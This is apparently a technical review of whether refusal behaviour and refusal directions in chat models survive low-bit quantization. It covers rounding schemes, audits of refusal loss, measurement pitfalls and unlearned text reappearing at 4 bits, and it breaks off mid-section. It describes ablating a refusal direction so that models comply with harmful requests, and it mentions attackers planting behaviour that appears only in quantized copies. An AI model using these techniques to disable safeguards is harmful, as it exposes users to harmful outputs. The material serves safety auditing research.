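# Do safety-relevant directions in language models survive low-bit quantization?

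## What is a safety direction, and what does low-bit rounding change?

Quantization stores a neural network's numbers in few bits by rounding each number to the nearest of a small set of values. Developers usually release a language model with 16 bits for each weight (a learned number that multiplies an input), which this report calls full precision. At full precision, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a modest-sized chat model from Meta with eight billion weights, takes up about 15 GiB, according to Kurt (2026) in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size, so the chat models that people run on phones and laptops are mostly 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Kaya (2026) observes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable, and assume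 that it refuses the same requests.

A safety direction is a direction in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. How far the activations extend along this direction affects whether the model behaves safely. Refusal, the best-studied case, depends partly on such a direction, and honesty and obedience to system instructions may too. Low-bit rounding changes the weights that produce these directions. How much the weights change depends on the build, meaning one quantized copy of a model, produced by one tool with one setting.

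### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest method picks a step size s, the gap between neighbouring quantized values, and stores each weight w as a whole number, q = round(w/s). When the model runs, the software uses s·q in place of w. The rounding error is s·q − w.

With b bits, a symmetric version of the method uses the whole numbers from −(2^(b−1) − 1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, so at 4 bits q runs from −7 to 7. The tool chooses s so that the largest weight in the group just fits, which gives s = max|w|/7. For a group of eight weights whose largest is 0.70, the step size is 0.1. The last column shows the same group with its largest weight changed to 2.10, which raises the step size to 0.3.

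| Original weight | q at s = 0.1 | Restored value | Rounding error | Restored value at s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (or 2.10) | 7 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 2.1 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.3 | +0.01 | −0.3 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| −0.22 | −2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.3 |
| 0.47 | 5 | 0.5 | +0.03 | 0.6 |
| −0.06 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.02 | 0.3 |

Within the grid's range, rounding error is at most half a step. But one large weight triples the step for its seven neighbours, so three of them round to zero instead of one. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the central difficulty of 4-bit quantization, because the largest value in a group sets the step while the ordinary values hold most of the information.

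The same formula gives the step at other bit widths. At 8 bits, the original group would have a step of 0.70/127, or about 0.0055, and the errors would be tiny. At 2 bits, the only available values would be −0.7, 0 and 0.7, and six of the eight weights would become zero. Each extra bit roughly halves the step. Kurt gives the usual approximation for the variance of the error, s²/12, so each extra bit cuts the variance to about a quarter.

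The remaining choice is group size. With smaller groups, each outlier affects fewer weights, but the software must store more scales. (The software multiplies each q by its group's scale, which equals the step size on an evenly spaced grid.) Many tools also store an offset for each group so that the grid doesn't have to be centred on zero. Because of this extra storage, a "4-bit" model uses more than 4 bits per weight. Kaya's 4-bit builds, which store a scale and an offset for each group, use 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 with groups of 32.

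### What gets rounded, and by which scheme

Quantization can round a model's weights, its activations and its attention cache (KV cache), which stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. A shorthand gives the number of bits used for each. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the usual arrangement on a laptop. W4A4 rounds the activations to 4 bits as well, which lets the hardware multiply 4-bit numbers directly. KV4 means the cache is also rounded to 4 bits. Jokar notes that the cache takes up more memory than the weights when texts are long or there are many users at once.

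Quantization rounds the weights once, before anyone uses the model, so the rounding errors are the same for every prompt. It rounds activations and the cache anew for every token, so those errors depend on the text.

Weight quantization schemes differ in how they choose the rounded values. Round-to-nearest, used in the worked example, ignores what each weight does. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns after each one, so that the layer's output on a small sample of text stays close to the original. AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the weights that multiply the largest activations, scales those weights up before rounding, and scales the activations down to match. The step size hardly changes, so the relative error on the scaled weights shrinks.

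The k-quants are a family of formats for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. They divide blocks of 256 weights into small groups and usually round the groups' scales too. Q4_K_M, the medium 4-bit variant, takes about 4.5 bits per weight by Kurt's estimate, though Kaya's builds of small models came to 5. Q2_K, the 2-bit format, takes about 2.6 bits per weight, based on the layout in the llama.cpp source file *k quants*.

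The remaining formats space their values unevenly. NF4, which *QLoRA* (2023) introduced for fine-tuning quantized models, places its 16 values at the quantiles of a normal distribution, with one scale for each 64 weights. The values are therefore densest near zero, where most weights lie (*Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference*, 2026). In MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, each value has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, and each group of 32 values shares a scale that must be a power of two (*Cruella*, 2026). FP8 uses eight bits for each number. Its E4M3 variant has eight values between each power of two and the next (*Golden Ruler*, 2026), so the gaps between values widen as the numbers grow.

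### The residual stream and the refusal direction

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, carries a long vector from layer to layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). This vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some normalization, each layer updates it in two stages:

x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's existing activation. If r̂ is a vector of length one, the dot product r̂·x measures how far the activation x extends in the direction r̂.

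The idea that a single such direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the residual stream just after the user's instruction, at the template tokens that lead into the reply. For each layer and each of these token positions they took a difference in means:

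r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This yields many candidate vectors for each model. The researchers kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts, where removing it had to suppress refusal and adding it had to induce refusal, with little other change to the model.

They repeated the procedure on 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For the removal test, they replaced every activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), which removes its component along the direction, at every layer and token. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but now they often complied. For the addition test, they added r to the activations at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for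 three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

The effect was large but varied with the model and system prompt. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the share that Qwen 7B answered from 7% to 79%. Llama-2 7B went from 0% to only 23% with its default system prompt, but reached 80% without one. General ability barely changed, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moving by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as more an existence proof than a study of how best to find the direction, and they say the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

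### More than one direction

Later work found that the direction varies with the kind of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and benign requests that only sound dangerous. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

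Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing a direction was more selective. On a pool containing all the kinds of refusal, removing the direction for general safety refusals turned only 2 to 14% of refusals into compliance, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70 to 87% into compliance. Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of internal features that the kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to a few of them.

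Work by other groups also suggests that refusal can involve more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the single direction as the one-cluster case of a larger subspace, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of benign requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. These results are compatible with the 2024 experiment, since one direction can still strongly control refusal. But a study that tracks only that direction through quantization could miss damage to the others.

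No single weight contains the direction. To remove it permanently, Arditi and colleagues had to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that intervening on 28 to 48% of the attention and MLP blocks before the chosen layer reproduced 88 to 101% of the full effect in four models. For Mistral-Small-3.2, a model with 24 billion weights, that came to ten blocks. These blocks are a minority of the network, but each holds millions of weights. Because all of those weights together produce the refusal direction, rounding can only disturb it and cannot delete it the way it sets a small weight to zero.

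### Three meanings of "survive"

Saying that a direction survives quantization may mean that it keeps its orientation. To test that, a researcher recomputes the difference in means inside the quantized copy and takes its cosine similarity with the original. Both vectors are estimated from a limited number of prompts, so even two estimates from the same model would differ a little. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that a cosine between a model and its quantized copy is uninterpretable without that same-model difference as a baseline.

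Saying that a direction survives quantization may instead mean that it keeps its causal effect, so that removing it from the quantized copy still disables refusal and adding it still induces refusal. To test this, the researcher has to intervene on the copy and read its replies. The direction can come from the original model or from the copy, and the two choices test slightly different things.

The claim that a safety direction survives quantization may also be about behaviour, tested without intervening in either model. The researcher gives the original model and its quantized copy the same prompts and counts flips, the prompts on which one refuses and the other complies. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the overall refusal rate, so the rate can stay the same even when the models respond differently to individual prompts.

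A direction can stay the same while the model's behavior changes. Suppose rounding adds the same vector c to the activations of every prompt. The harmful mean and the harmless mean both move by c, so their difference stays the same and the cosine between the old and new directions is exactly 1. (Varshney makes the same point about the part of the error that is constant across prompts.) Removing the direction may well still disable refusal. But the reading along the direction has moved by r̂·c for every prompt, and the model may now answer borderline requests differently. Whether it does depends on the decision margin, which is how far the model's internal score lies from the point at which its choice would change. A direction may also rotate by several degrees without changing any of the model's choices, if every test prompt has a wide margin.

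### Four meanings of "low-magnitude"

One suspicion is that quantization harms safety in particular because safety depends on small numbers, which rounding destroys. "Small" can mean at least four things here, and they lead to different predictions.

Rounding turns any weight smaller than half a step into zero. If refusal relied on such weights, it should fail first at 2 or 3 bits and in large groups, and NF4, which has finer steps near zero, should protect it better than an evenly spaced grid. But a weight's size may be a poor guide to its importance. When Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest weights in 16 bits lowered it only to 22.4, and keeping a random 1% did not help. Keeping the 1% that multiply the largest activations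 lowered it to 11.4. However, they tested general ability and did not measure refusal.

Rounding can erase the small changes that safety training makes to weights, even when the weights themselves are large. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight that training moved from 0.11 to 0.13 rounds to 0.1 both before and after training. Coarse enough rounding should therefore move the model back towards what it was before safety training and make it more compliant.

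Refusal may be represented in activation channels with a narrow range. A channel is one coordinate of the activation vector. Outlier channels span a far wider range than the others, and when many channels share one scale, the outliers set the rounding step for all of them, so the narrow channels are rounded coarsely. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes how outliers inflate a shared scale in the attention cache. If refusal is represented in the narrow channels, rounding the activations or the cache should damage it far more than rounding only the weights, and having fewer values share each scale should repair much of the damage.

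A direction usually runs across many channels, so it can account for a tiny share of the activation's total variance even if none of those channels has a narrow range. Such low-variance directions can matter a great deal. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) finds that 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance at one point in the residual stream. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions, which hold about 95% of the variance, still raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. If rounding noise spreads evenly over all directions, it should drown out the low-variance ones first, whichever tensor the tool rounds.

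A rival prediction to all four is that the errors mostly average out. If a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs writes to the residual stream and has rounding errors E, the shift along the refusal direction is the sum of r̂ᵢ·Eᵢⱼ·xⱼ over nearly 17 million weights. The typical shift is about 0.29 times s times the length of x, where s is the rounding step, if the errors have mean zero, are uncorrelated with one another, and each have variance s²/12. *KBBQ* (2026) lists the first two conditions among the standard assumptions of such analyses. If the errors were all half a step in size and all pushed the same way, the shift could be about 7,000 times larger, assuming r̂ and x are spread evenly over their coordinates. Averaging also helps preserve the small weight changes from safety training. With a step of 0.1, a change of 0.02 disappears in about four weights out of five, but about one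 in five crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a full 0.1, so the mean change is still 0.02.

This argument's assumptions may not hold. A build contains one fixed pattern of errors, which may be related to the refusal direction or to the activations that pass through the matrix. A few outlier channels, or a massive activation (a single value thousands of times larger than typical ones), can also dominate x and leave far fewer terms to average over. Kaya tested the prediction on small chat models. Randomly shuffled errors of the same size had close to no effect on refusal on average, but the real rounding errors shifted it in some models.

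## How much does refusal change after quantization, and does the scheme matter?

At 8 bits, audits find little or no loss of refusal. At 4 bits, reported changes range from none to a loss of 68 percentage points, and two audits of the same scheme can reach opposite conclusions. This spread comes partly from real differences between models and builds, and partly from how the researchers ran the models and counted refusals.

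*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scored compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. It found moderate quantization mostly harmless, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). Later audits looked at refusal more closely and tested more formats.

### An audit of 51 builds

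*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most alarming numbers. It audits 51 pairs of model and format, drawn from six models with between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights, GGUF formats from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Six of the pairs are baselines, at 16 bits for the four smaller models and at 8 bits for the two largest.

Kadadekar asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's output with that of a reference answer. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, BERTScore changed by less than two points while refusal dropped by 12 to 68 points. The other four, all Qwen2.5 models, also refused less, but their text quality fell too, so a quality check would have flagged them.

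The drops of 12 to 68 points are in keyword refusal, which is measured by searching each reply for about 15 typical refusal phrases. Kadadekar also reports judged refusal, for which another language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, classifies each reply as a refusal or not. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the project behind the audit, gives both measures for many of the builds. Each rate is based on about 220 harmful prompts.

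| Build | Keyword refusal, baseline → quantized | Judged refusal, baseline → quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q4_K_M | 93.6% → 90.5% | 100% → 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | 93.6% → 36.8% | 100% → 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 93.6% → 31.8% | 100% → 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q4_K_M | 76.4% → 66.4% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% |
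| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | 84.1% → 36.4% | 91.8% → 62.3% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% |

In the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell 57 points when measured by keywords but only about two points when measured by the judge. Most of the keyword drop is probably a change of wording, although Banterhearts warns that the judge may also count garbled text as a refusal. Q4_K_M, the most popular of the k-quants, changed judged refusal by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are smaller when measured by the judge but still large.

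Kadadekar found that the quantized models that refused less often also gave longer refusals with more varied openings. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that". Matching against a fixed list of phrases catches fewer of these refusals.

Some of the smaller losses are uncertain. The two Mistral 7B builds lost 12 and 16 points, but Banterhearts gives 18 points as the smallest change that the refusal test can reliably detect. The published figures also differ in places. The largest judged change under Q2_K is 16.4 points in Kadadekar's paper and 9.1 in the technical report.

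### Did rounding cause the losses?

Kadadekar's design can't show that rounding alone caused the AWQ and GPTQ losses. One reason to doubt it is that text quality rose in both builds of Llama-3.2-1B. BERTScore went up by 8.3 points with AWQ and 8.5 with GPTQ, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, went up by 26 and 27. Rounding adds errors to a model, so it is hard to see how it would make a very small model so much better at ordinary writing tasks.

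Compliance with harmful requests can't have raised the quantized models' quality scores, because those scores come from a separate set of ordinary tasks, such as summarization, question answering and code generation. Banterhearts suggests that it did, by producing longer and more fluent text than a short refusal. The Q4_K_M build of the same model gained only 1.9 points of BERTScore.

A likelier explanation is that the AWQ and GPTQ models ran in different software from the baselines. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the baselines and GGUF builds ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. Banterhearts acknowledges that this difference may have contributed to the results.

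Both sets of runs picked the most probable token at each step and used each model's own chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. But two programs can fill in the same template differently, for example by adding a default system message, which can affect refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B's default system prompt made its refusals much harder to disable.

Differences in arithmetic between the two programs are probably too small to explain the losses. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, put the same 2,400 questions to two models that choose from fixed lists of answers. Moving the unquantized models from Transformers to llama.cpp changed 0.25% and 0.67% of the choices. Within a single program, 4-bit quantization changed 3.5 to 5.8%. These were classification tasks, so the figures may not carry over to refusal.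 But if switching programs explains much of a 60-point loss, the prompt or a setting is a more likely cause than the arithmetic.

The AWQ and GPTQ builds both ran in Transformers, so comparing them avoids differences in software. For Llama-3.2-3B, judged refusal was 77% under AWQ and 78% under GPTQ. The two methods choose their rounded values in different ways, so such similar losses suggest a shared cause. That could be the software or the 4-bit format with groups of 128 weights that both methods used. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rates were 75.5% under AWQ and 62.3% under GPTQ, and this gap must come from the builds themselves.

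The judge may have changed as well. Banterhearts used Qwen 2.5 7B for its earliest labels and Gemma for later ones. It then used Gemma to relabel the two largest models, so the remaining Qwen labels appear to be those for the baselines and GGUF builds of the two Llama models. If so, the judged losses in the Llama rows for AWQ and GPTQ come from comparing Qwen's labels for the baselines with Gemma's labels for the quantized models.

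Kadadekar checked Gemma's labels against a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them. Every build that Kadadekar had flagged stayed in the same category. This makes a labelling mistake less likely, but it doesn't show whether the software or the rounding changed the replies. Finding out would require running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same prompts.

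### Audits that found smaller changes

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. They measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, using a panel of six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit AWQ left attack success the same or lowered it. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety behaviour to begin with and whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

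They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At high temperatures, vulnerable models often refused a prompt on one run and answered it on another, even when average attack success barely changed. The combined harm from quantization and temperature was mostly no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested GPTQ on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, three of them adapted to medicine. They ran the original and quantized models in the same library with the same prompt format. They measured refusal with 450 harmful medical requests and a keyword classifier, and found no measurable drop at 8 bits.

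At 4 bits, the change in refusal depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, although its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell only from 59.6% to 58.9%. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often, but its score on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical conversation, fell from 0.494 to 0.380. Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that accuracy and refusal can degrade independently.

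The evidence for that conclusion is modest. With 450 prompts, Qwen's 6.6-point loss is only just outside the range expected from chance if the two sets of replies were independent samples. The HealthBench scores are also questionable because each model graded its own answers. Refusal rates before quantization ranged from 10% to 75%, so the choice of model mattered far more than quantization did.

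Abbas and colleagues studied eight chat models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, also using a single library. They compared the 16-bit originals with NF4 and with LLM.int8(), a method that rounds weights and activations to 8 bits but keeps outlier channels at 16 bits. They gave each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. Under NF4, four of the eight models refused significantly less often, and none refused significantly more often.

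Refusal fell most in SmolLM2-1.7B, by 18.5 percentage points under NF4. In that model, 28.1% of the prompts flipped. Together, these figures imply that about 23% of prompts went from refusal to non-refusal and about 5% went the other way.

Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by only 0.4 points, and 0.8% of prompts flipped. In Kadadekar's audit, the same model's keyword refusal rate fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. Storing this model's weights in 4 bits therefore does not by itself destroy refusal. Either AWQ and GPTQ damage refusal in a way that NF4 and Q4_K_M don't, or much of the reported loss came from something other than rounding.

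The remaining audits are less reassuring about 4-bit methods in general. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four quantization techniques on Llama and Mistral models, using four benchmarks and some human evaluation. Twagirayezu and Mitra report that the study covered 66 quantized variants of four models and that no method was consistently the safest. They also report that *Q-resafe* (2025) found safety losses from both methods that round a finished model and methods that train the model to tolerate rounding.

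### Refusal of harmless requests

A quantized model can also start refusing requests it should answer. Abbas and colleagues tested this with 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. The average refusal rate across the eight models barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% under NF4, but it rose a lot in some models and fell a lot in others.

| Model | Change in refusal of safe prompts under NF4 | Change in refusal of harmful prompts under NF4 |
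|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.4 points | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +5.2 points | −0.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −7.2 points | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.2 points | −0.8 |

A test on plainly harmful requests can miss a change in refusal. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench prompts and the NF4 copy refused nearly as many, but the copy was much more likely to answer borderline questions. The AdvBench requests may lie too far from this model's decision point for a moderate shift to show. The borderline questions were safe, so the shift made the model more useful, but it could also weaken refusal of harmful requests that are less blatant than those in AdvBench.

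### Why audits disagree

One source of disagreement is calibration data, the sample of text that GPTQ and AWQ use to choose the rounded values. Two GPTQ builds of the same model can differ a great deal if their makers used different samples. Twagirayezu and Mitra first calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, then on 128 medical exam questions. The new calibration cut Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA accuracy from 53.1% to 26.9%, close to guessing on questions with four options. They did not measure refusal in the second set of builds, but a change this large could plausibly affect refusal too. NF4 and plain round-to-nearest need no calibration data, so their results can't vary in this way.

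Builds with the same label can also differ in bits per weight. Banterhearts lists Q4_K_M at 4.85 bits and its own AWQ and GPTQ builds at about 4.0. The extra bits can't fully explain why Q4_K_M kept more refusal, since Q3_K_S, at about 3.5 bits, also kept more than AWQ and GPTQ in the same data. An attacker can also arrange rounding errors so that harmful behaviour appears only in the quantized copy, which is another reason to test the build itself.

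Small models seem more fragile, but size predicts the loss of refusal poorly. Of the eight models Abbas and colleagues tested, the largest, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost the most refusal, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B lost almost none. How firmly a model refuses before quantization may matter more. In Prasad and Pal's audit, the model that clearly failed had the weakest baseline refusal. The audits with detailed results by model include none above 8 billion weights, so they give little guidance about larger models.

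The method of counting refusals can create a change where none exists. Abbas and colleagues set this out in a short formula. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of real refusals that a detector catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured refusal rate is then

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Write f for the full-precision model and q for the quantized copy. The measured change is

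m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

The first term is the true change, shrunk by the detector's ordinary mistakes. The other two terms vanish if the detector is equally accurate on both models. If it isn't, they can make refusal appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose both models refuse 90% of harmful requests, and the detector never mistakes another kind of reply for a refusal. If it catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 60% of the copy's, the measured refusal rate falls from 81% to 54%.

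Keyword detectors can miss many refusals. The first one that Abbas and colleagues used caught only a third of the refusals in a sample labelled by two people, though the sample deliberately included known detector failures. One model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the phrase list did not match. Other refusals began after a long preamble, beyond the 200 characters that the detector searched. A corrected detector caught 80%.

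They then used the human labels to estimate the true effect of NF4 across all eight models. Refusal fell by 4.7 points according to the corrected keyword detector. By their estimate, 2.6 of those points were replies that became harmful, about 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed. They assumed that human labels relate to the automatic ones in the same way for both models. If that relation differed by as little as 2.6 points, the rise in harmful replies could disappear or double, and the sample of 100 labelled replies was too small to rule this out.

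Finally, a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four unquantized chat models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced a refusal under some settings and compliance under others. An audit that samples one reply per prompt from each model will therefore count some flips that quantization didn't cause. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reduces this problem on one of its tests by averaging over three random seeds.

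Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but small numerical differences can still change the output. When Abbas and colleagues changed only the order of the prompts given to SmolLM2-1.7B, 35 of 520 refusal labels changed under LLM.int8(), compared with one at 16 bits. The labels changed in both directions, so the overall refusal rate stayed almost the same. An audit can therefore measure the average refusal rate well without reliably identifying which prompts changed label.

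### Results by scheme

The table separates results by scheme and by audit, because the same scheme often did well in one audit and badly in another.

| Scheme | Models | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, Q8_0 to Q4_K_M | Six models, 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights | Judged refusal changed by at most 2.7 points | Kadadekar |
| GGUF, Q3_K_S | The same six | Judged refusal changed by at most 8.2 points | Kadadekar |
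| GGUF, Q2_K | The same six | Judged refusal changed by at most 16.4 points | Kadadekar |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Five of those six | Keyword refusal fell by 14 to 62 points, but the baseline ran in different software | Banterhearts |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Nine models from six families | Attack success stayed the same or fell in seven, and nearly doubled in SmolLM3-3B | Prasad and Pal |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Kadadekar's six | Keyword refusal fell by 12 to 68 points, with the same problem of software | Banterhearts |
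| GPTQ, 4-bit | Five general and medical models, 7 to 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.6 points of keyword refusal, and Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly | Twagirayezu and Mitra |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | The same five | No measurable loss | Twagirayezu and Mitra |
| NF4 | Eight models, 0.1 to 1.7 billion weights | Refusal fell by an estimated 3.6 points on average, and by 18.5 by keyword count in the worst case | Abbas and colleagues |
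| LLM.int8() | The same eight | Refusal rose slightly on average | Abbas and colleagues |

Bit width has a clearer effect on refusal than the quantization scheme does. At 8 bits, the change in refusal is close to zero across several methods, while the GGUF losses grow below 4 bits. Q4_K_M has the best 4-bit results in this table, but they come from one audit of six models, and the change of software makes the comparison with AWQ and GPTQ less reliable.

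The choice of method can still matter for a particular model. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 13 more points of judged refusal under AWQ than under GPTQ in the same software, but AWQ did slightly worse than GPTQ on Mistral 7B by keyword count. Kharinaev and colleagues also found that the best 4-bit method varied. At 2 bits, they found that vector quantization was more clearly the best. It rounds several weights together to the nearest entry in a shared list of patterns.

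## Does rounding erase the small weight changes made by safety training?

Safety training makes small weight changes, and this sense of "low-magnitude" gives a stronger argument that quantization destroys safety than the other three senses set out earlier. If none of these changes moved a weight across a rounding boundary, quantizing the model before or after safety training would produce the same model.

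The best evidence for this argument comes from unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to make a model forget particular text while keeping its other abilities.

### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and used two basic methods to make them forget this text. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the text, and negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to treat the text as an answer to avoid. Both can severely damage a model, so the researchers also tested four variants that add a penalty for losing other knowledge.

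With those four variants, the full-precision models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and the 4-bit models kept 83%. The effect was sharp for one NPO variant. The researchers gave the model the start of a passage from the novels and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, from 0 to 100. It scored 0.4 in full precision, 0.9 at 8 bits and 66.0 at 4 bits. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 in full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so rounding alone doesn't create this knowledge.

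Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning usually uses a learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B's main training used a peak of 0.0003. By their formula, the gap between rounded values is also 16 times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits, which would explain why unlearning survives in 8-bit copies.

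Later measurements showed the same effect, though it was not always as large. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearned models in full precision kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the news articles, compared with about 54% at 4 bits.

### How large is a real 4-bit step?

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, directly measured the weight changes from unlearning. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to forget news articles, using gradient ascent with a penalty for losing other knowledge. The mean change per weight was 0.0000297, and 83% of the weights did not change at all. The 4-bit step was 0.268, about 9,000 times larger than the mean change, and they found that essentially 100% of the weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

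But a step of 0.268 is far coarser than a normal 4-bit build would use. Mishra and Mehreen define the step as the range of the weights divided by the number of available values. Their steps at 16, 8 and 4 bits all correspond to a range of about 4.3, so they appear to have used a single range for the whole model. Practical 4-bit formats set a separate scale for each small group of weights.

Yuan and Yuan (2026) give a realistic step size in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. They quantized the same type of model to 4 bits using GPTQ with groups of 128 weights. Typically, weights within about 0.0035 of zero were rounded to zero, which implies a step of about 0.007. Mishra and Mehreen's 4-bit step is nearly 40 times as large. Even their 8-bit step, 0.0167, is larger than Yuan and Yuan's 4-bit step.

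The forgotten text did return in Mishra and Mehreen's own 4-bit test, where the score for copied text rose from 0 to 24.4. They quantized the model with bitsandbytes, a standard library, so the step of 0.268 can't explain the result.

### Small changes can survive on average

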